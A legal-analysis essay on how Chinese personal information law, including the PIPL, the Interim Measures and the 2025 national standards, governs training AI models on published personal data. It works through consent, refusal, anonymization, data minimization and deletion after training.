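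The contextual reading makes sense for a model that learns what faces look like in general. It is much less convincing once the model can produce a named person's face, and You doubts that a company can keep the two separate. In You's example, a Chinese video model freely generated Hollywood stars on its first day, but the developer blocked this on the second, after film studios protested. The model could presumably still produce the faces. Unless the courts or the legislature settle the point, the safer course is to get separate consent for any photograph that the training data links to a name. Context makes no difference for children under 14, because all their information is sensitive.

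### A profile, a post and a portrait

Suppose a crawler working for a developer of general-purpose models collects three pages.

The first example is an accountant's profile, which she published on her own website for anyone to read. It lists her qualifications, past employers, office address and mobile number. It resembles one of Cheng's examples, a professor's homepage with telephone numbers and an email address. Training a language model on her qualifications and job history is probably within a reasonable scope under Article 6, because the information is not sensitive and the effect on her is slight. Including her mobile number is harder to defend because the model does not need it. If the developer instead built a tool that ranks accountants for employers, the effect on her could be major, and the developer would need her consent.

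The second page is a forum post in which a man describes his bipolar disorder and asks about medication. If only approved members can read the forum, the post is not public under Cheng's definition and the developer cannot rely on this ground. If the forum is open, the post is public, but he wrote it to get advice from other patients and is unlikely to have expected it to train a commercial model. An employer who learned of the diagnosis might also hold it against him. The developer should therefore get his separate consent or leave the post out. The case against using it is stronger if the forum had promised its users not to allow AI training. Under the court's explanatory text, as You summarizes it, a platform that breaks such a promise may exceed the reasonable scope. If his sister had written the post without asking him, the disclosure might be unlawful.

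The third is a portrait of a teacher on a photographer's website, with her name in the caption. She agreed to its publication there, so the disclosure was lawful. A licence from the photographer does not replace any consent the developer needs from her. Under Article 1019 of the Civil Code, the owner of rights in a portrait may not use or publish it without the sitter's consent, and Cheng cites this rule as an example of a personality right limiting another person's rights. On the strict reading, the developer also needs the teacher's separate consent to train on the picture. On the contextual reading, it might use the picture to teach a model about lighting or facial expressions without asking her, preferably after deleting the caption. If users can then generate recognizable pictures of her and publish them, she has a claim under Article 4 of the Opinion on either reading.

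### How a person can refuse

The accountant might not want her profile in a training set. Article 27 of the PIPL requires her refusal to be explicit but doesn't prescribe a form, so she could write to the developer, list the addresses of her pages and state that she refuses to let them be used for training. She should keep a dated copy. She could also use her right under Article 45 to consult and copy the information the developer holds about her.

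She could post a notice on her website refusing AI training instead of writing to every company. The notice would be explicit enough, but a developer might argue that its crawler never read the notice, and neither Article 27 nor the Opinion deals with such notices. A robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, is less certain to count as a user's refusal on a shared platform, because it reflects the wishes of the site's operator rather than those of the users whose information is on the site.

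Her main difficulty is knowing whom to write to. Many companies crawl the web, datasets change hands, and the profile may be in a copy of a page she has since deleted. *已公开个人信息合理处理的实践困境及因应之策* (2024) lists the opt-out and the right to deletion among the parts of the system that work badly in practice. You expects developers to go on keeping their training data secret while the law on faces and voices is unsettled. Wang Wanqing proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people can intervene.

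This is a serious weakness in Cheng's 2020 account. Once information is public, people control it mainly through their power to refuse its use, and they cannot use that power against a company they do not know about. Enforcing the PIPL's duty of notice would help. Before it starts training, a developer could publish the list of sites it crawls and an address where people can send refusals. Leaving out a page at that stage is far easier than removing its contents from a finished model.

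Refusal may also have limits where the law required the disclosure. Ning thinks a refusal has no effect if it would defeat the purpose of the publication, and Liu also supports exceptions. A litigant could not use Article 27 to make a legal database remove a judgment if that would defeat the reason for publishing it. Refusing AI training is different because the judgment stays online for anyone to read.

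## Anonymization, data minimization and the duties of providers

A developer that has no consent and cannot rely on prior publication may try to take its data outside the PIPL by anonymizing it. Article 4 excludes anonymized information, so a developer that truly anonymizes a dataset no longer needs a legal basis to train on it. How much this helps depends on what counts as personal information and how thoroughly the developer must anonymize the data.

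### Relating to a person and identifying one

In a 2024 article on the scope of personal information, Cheng argues that information should count as personal only if it both relates to a person and identifies one, because the legal concept has widened steadily since the Cybersecurity Law. On this reading, a list of symptoms with no clue to the patient is not personal information, because it relates to someone but does not identify them. Nor are a clinic's opening hours, which might help someone work out which doctor was on duty but are not about the doctor.

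Whether information identifies someone also depends on who is trying to identify them, so Cheng limits which people and methods count. A hospital can identify a patient from an admission number that a stranger could not link to anyone.

Cheng accepts that anonymization cannot remove every chance of identification but still considers it important for protecting people. The wording of Article 73 seems stricter, since it requires that anonymized information cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored. De-identification only prevents identification by someone who lacks additional information. A company that replaces names with codes and keeps the key has only de-identified its data, so the PIPL still applies to that data.

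### How anonymous is anonymous enough?

Companies have hardly used the exemption. Xu Ke (2024), in *复活僵尸法条*, calls it a zombie clause and gives three reasons: companies worry that their methods will fall short of the law or ruin the data, regulators suspect a loophole, and users suspect an empty promise. Zhao Jingwu (2024), in *个人信息匿名化的理论基础与制度建构*, traces the problem to the two conditions in Article 73. Zhao would treat information as impossible to restore if a prior risk assessment shows that restoring it would take far more skill and time than an ordinary party would accept. *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系*, an article on generative AI, also favours moving from an absolute standard to a relative one.

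A relative standard has to specify whose ability to identify people matters. Xu compares four answers from foreign law:

- anyone in the world, as in the recitals of the GDPR
- a motivated intruder without specialist knowledge, as in British guidance
- the company that supplies the data, as in Japan
- the recipient, as in American rules on health data

Xu judges whether data is anonymous by whether the recipient could identify anyone, counting only means that are reasonably likely to be used. This excludes hacking and wildly disproportionate effort. Under this test, if a hospital gave coded records to a developer and kept the key, the records would be anonymous in the developer's hands. Xu relies partly on a 2023 judgment of the EU's General Court. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2025, but accepted that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who cannot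 identify anyone.

Cheng's limits on persons and means also point towards a relative standard, but they do not commit Cheng to Xu's choice of the recipient as the reference point. That choice suits a laboratory with one set of hospital records, but it is less reassuring when the recipient can also match the records against billions of web pages it has crawled.

Xu would also judge each stage of processing separately. De-identified data that goes into processing is still personal information and needs a legal basis, because someone could restore it by linking it to other data. Information that comes out of processing counts as anonymized if it is not meant to single anyone out, and Xu gives the example of information for training large models. The developer's aim is a poor test, because a model built to draft letters may still reproduce someone's address.

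At the September 2026 forum in Jinan, Wang Limei of China University of Political Science and Law said that as re-identification improves, anonymization has to meet a higher standard and masked data can become personal information again, China Youth Daily reports. Shao Hua, a security director at the video company Kuaishou, warned that models can combine harmless fragments into sensitive facts. Ordinary statistics already carry this risk. Xu cites the US Census Bureau's finding that its published 2010 figures could be used to reconstruct the sex, age, race, ethnicity and detailed location of 46% of the population.

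Qi Yingcheng (2021), in *我国个人信息匿名化规则的检视与替代选择*, concludes from this remaining risk that the law should not exempt anonymized data. Qi would treat it as personal information with low identifiability and attach lighter duties to it. The proposal is sensible for new legislation, but Article 4 of the PIPL excludes anonymized data from the definition of personal information.

Differential privacy makes the remaining risk measurable. It adds random noise to a calculation so that no single record has much influence on the result. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any given result may differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε. At ε = 0, the results reveal nothing about the record. Xu gives ε = 1 as the generally accepted ideal, which allows a factor of about 2.7. A developer can apply the method during training to limit what the model learns from each document, but protecting each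 page separately does much less for a person whose telephone number appears on 300 pages.

Regulators have not settled on a threshold for anonymization. A draft national standard of September 2025, *Data Security Technology — Guidelines and Evaluation Methods for Anonymization of Personal Information*, would require both irreversibility and an "extremely low" risk of re-identification (Mok, 2025). Xu had warned that an earlier draft, which required the risk to be close to zero, could leave the exemption as ineffective as before.

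### A forum post without a name

Suppose a woman writes about her illness on an open patients' forum, and a developer's filter deletes her username. The post still gives her town, which has 50,000 people, her exact age, her sex and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If one resident in 80 is her age and half are women, the expected number of matches is:

50,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.03

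Since the woman exists, this is roughly the number of other residents who would match. The chance that she is the only match is about 97%, assuming that age, sex and disease are independent. If the disease were ten times as common among women of her age, the chance would still be about 73%.

A unique description identifies a person only when someone connects it to a name. A neighbour might do this from memory, and the developer might do it with its own data if the same crawl contains a local news story about a fundraiser for a woman with that disease.

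The post relates to her because it describes her health. For Cheng, whether it identifies her depends on which persons and means count. A neighbour's private knowledge might not count, but matching two pages in its own dataset is ordinary for a developer. Xu's test leads to the same result because the developer is the recipient and holds both pages. The post therefore fails the first condition of Article 73 and is still sensitive personal information. It probably fails the second condition as well if the developer has kept the original crawl, because the developer can look up the username it deleted.

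*个人信息流通利用的制度基础* (Gao Fuping, 2022) helps explain why the filter failed. Gao distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name, from indirect identifiers and quasi-identifiers. Quasi-identifiers, such as town, age and sex, reveal much more in combination than alone. In Gao's view, the PIPL's rules on anonymization and de-identification address the risk in the information itself but do little about the risk from analysing it. Gao wants companies to remove direct identifiers and also control any attempt to identify people.

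The developer could make the post vaguer. If it replaced the town with a province of 50 million people and the exact age with a ten-year band, about 310 people would match. It would also have to remove the hospital's name, the woman's job and any other details in her story that would reduce that number. This is feasible for a few thousand medical posts, but it is a lot of work for a web crawl, where dropping the post is easier.

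### Purpose and data minimization

A developer must limit the personal information it collects even when it has a legal basis. Article 6 of the PIPL requires that processing have a clear and reasonable purpose, relate directly to that purpose, and use the method that affects people least. It also limits collection to the smallest scope needed for the purpose.

A parcel service can easily limit the data it collects to the smallest necessary scope, because it needs an address but not a date of birth. The developer of a general-purpose model wants it to answer unforeseen questions, so almost any text might help. If "training a model" is a sufficient purpose, the smallest necessary scope could be the whole public web.

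Wu Teng (2024), in *人工智能时代个人数据保护的困境与出路*, warns that minimization becomes hard to apply once purpose limitation fails. Wu reads the PIPL as allowing broad purposes but requiring processing methods to relate directly to them. A company would have to disclose model training, user profiling and personalized services as separate purposes and explain the risks of each, but it would not have to announce every step.

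In *生成式人工智能对个人信息保护的挑战与治理路径*, Wan Meixiu (2024) would replace the purpose test with a risk test, so that developers minimize the danger to people rather than the amount of data. Zhang Xinbao would keep the purpose test but interpret it loosely for training.

Wu's reading fits the statute best. Article 6 ties the amount of data to the purpose, and a court cannot substitute risk for purpose just because the rule is inconvenient for a new technology. Risk is still relevant to deciding which method affects people least.

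Cheng's closest argument to data minimization is the condition of mildest means in the 2020 article on reasonable use. Applied to training, this condition would mean examining particular kinds of information. For example, a customer-service model has to learn how people complain about late deliveries, but it can do so without their names and order numbers. A developer that claims to need such details could test the claim by training two small models, one with the details and one without. If the second performs as well, the details are not necessary.

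A more specific rule covers web crawlers. Under Article 24 of the Regulation on Network Data Security Management, in force since 1 January 2025, a company must delete or anonymize personal information that its automated tools unavoidably collect unnecessarily or without the consent the law requires, as Mo (2024) notes in *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models*. The State Council issued this regulation, so it ranks above the Interim Measures. It allows for unavoidable over-collection by crawlers but does not permit developers to train on the excess.

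Anonymizing personal information is itself processing. Xu would justify it without consent through the principle of good faith in Article 5 of the PIPL and a flexible balancing of interests. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng's view that only consent or a statutory permission makes processing lawful. For excess data collected by a crawler, Article 24 is a firmer basis because it requires the company to delete or anonymize the data.

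### What the Interim Measures require of providers

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A start-up that adapts another firm's model must therefore ask where the model came from, although the Measures do not say how far it has to investigate. If the training data includes personal information, the provider needs consent or another ground under the PIPL. The provider must also take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

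Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a personal information processor when personal information is involved. Mo, drawing on a 2023 textbook by Cheng and Wang Yuan, identifies the processor as whoever independently decides the purpose and method of processing. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT to individuals, it decides both and is the processor. When a business customer sends data through OpenAI's programming interface and gives the instructions, Mo treats the customer as the processor. By the same test, the model's developer would remain the processor for the data it chose for training, regardless of who later buys access.

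Under Article 11, providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that can identify a user, or unlawfully pass these to others. They must deal promptly with requests to consult, copy, correct, supplement or delete personal information. The PIPL determines what counts as unlawful, so a provider can keep identifiable chats for training if it has a legal basis for doing so.

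Cheng's 2026 article on reputation uses Article 7 for its rules on data quality and does not discuss Articles 9 and 11. Cheng classifies the duties to keep output accurate as duties of means, so a provider that takes the required steps has not breached them merely because the model still produces a falsehood. If the same reasoning applied to personal information, one telephone number that got past a good filter would not prove a breach of the duty to filter, but the developer would still need a legal basis for using the number.

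Regulators can check much of this because Article 19 lets them require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and its annotation rules. Individuals have no equivalent power, which makes their right to make requests under Article 11 harder to exercise.

### Deletion after training

Article 47 of the PIPL requires a processor to delete personal information when, for example, the processing has achieved its purpose, the person withdraws consent or the processing was unlawful. If the processor does not delete it, the person can demand deletion.

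Deleting personal information is routine for a stored dataset but not for a trained model, which does not look up its training data when it answers. Training has adjusted billions of numerical parameters, and what the model learned about one person is spread among them. Mo concludes that deleting the source text does not change the model, which may still produce the information. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made the same point at the Jinan forum.

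Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes models "regurgitating" personal data that came from scraping or from users' inputs. China's computer emergency response centre has warned that such leaks are common in domestic models and that crafted prompts can extract identifying details, according to Caixin Global.

The surest remedy is to remove the person's data and retrain the model from scratch, but no company can do this for every request. Research on "machine unlearning" looks for cheaper alternatives. In one method, SISA, the developer splits the data into parts and trains on each separately, so that a deletion affects only one part. The developer has to plan for this before training, and Mo reports doubts about whether such methods are affordable for large models. Invented facts are a further problem, because if a model makes up a criminal record for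 someone, there is no source document to delete.

Mo therefore expects attention to move to the model's output, where a filter can stop it from giving someone's address. Filters are cheap and quick, but they leave the parameters unchanged, and a differently worded question may get past them. Mo, citing Cheng and Wang's textbook, does not count a deletion as effective if the processor or others can still access, read or use the information, so a filter that users can evade does not meet the standard.

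Article 47 makes an exception when deletion is technically hard to achieve, but the processor must then stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. This limits how much the exception helps developers, since running a model that still contains the information may count as using it. The wording of Article 47 does not settle whether a court should accept a strong filter as a way to stop that use or require the company to withdraw the model.

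### The 2025 standards

Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, turn many of these duties into checks. GB/T 45652-2025 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services as a whole and supports the filing and testing of public services. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself unlawful.

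| Check | Sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Data the provider collected itself | At least 1,000 items for records, 100 for forbidden material | Records for every item, no forbidden material |
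| Users' inputs | At least 10% of inputs or 1,000 items | A record of authorization for every item |

The listed risks include political content, discrimination and infringements of privacy and personal information rights. A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items could contain 160 bad ones and still pass. In a dataset of a billion documents, a 2% failure rate would mean 20 million bad ones. These tolerances are for quality control and do not make it lawful to use any item left in the dataset.

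The standards are less consistent on consent. GB/T 45652 requires consent *or* another statutory ground, as the PIPL does, but its test for pre-training data involves checking for a record of each person's authorization. A developer that relies on prior publication would have no such record. In CSET's translation, GB/T 45654 joins consent and the other grounds with "and", which, read literally, would always require consent. A recommended standard cannot remove the other grounds in Article 13, but a cautious developer should record which ground it relies on for each source.

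GB/T 45654 gives individuals and websites more help with refusals than the PIPL does. Providers may not collect material that others have expressly placed off limits, such as through a robots.txt file or an individual's refusal. Providers must also let users switch off training on their inputs, for instance within four clicks of the main screen. A switch that is on by default would not amount to explicit consent, so the provider also needs the authorization record.

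GB/T 45652 only recommends anonymizing or de-identifying personal information, but it requires providers to delete people's information on request within a set time and to label each training batch so that they can trace its contents. Providers could use the labels to find which batch contained someone's data, but the standard has no test for whether a finished model still retains it. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

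### The 2026 draft rules

In August 2026, China's internet regulator was seeking public comment on draft rules for companies that handle personal information on a large scale. According to Caixin Global, the proposed measures include encryption, de-identification, access controls and anonymization, and the draft encourages data labelling, certification and online identity authentication. The rules would likely apply to large chatbot companies, since China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025. The draft is not binding, and a developer cannot cite it as a legal basis for training.
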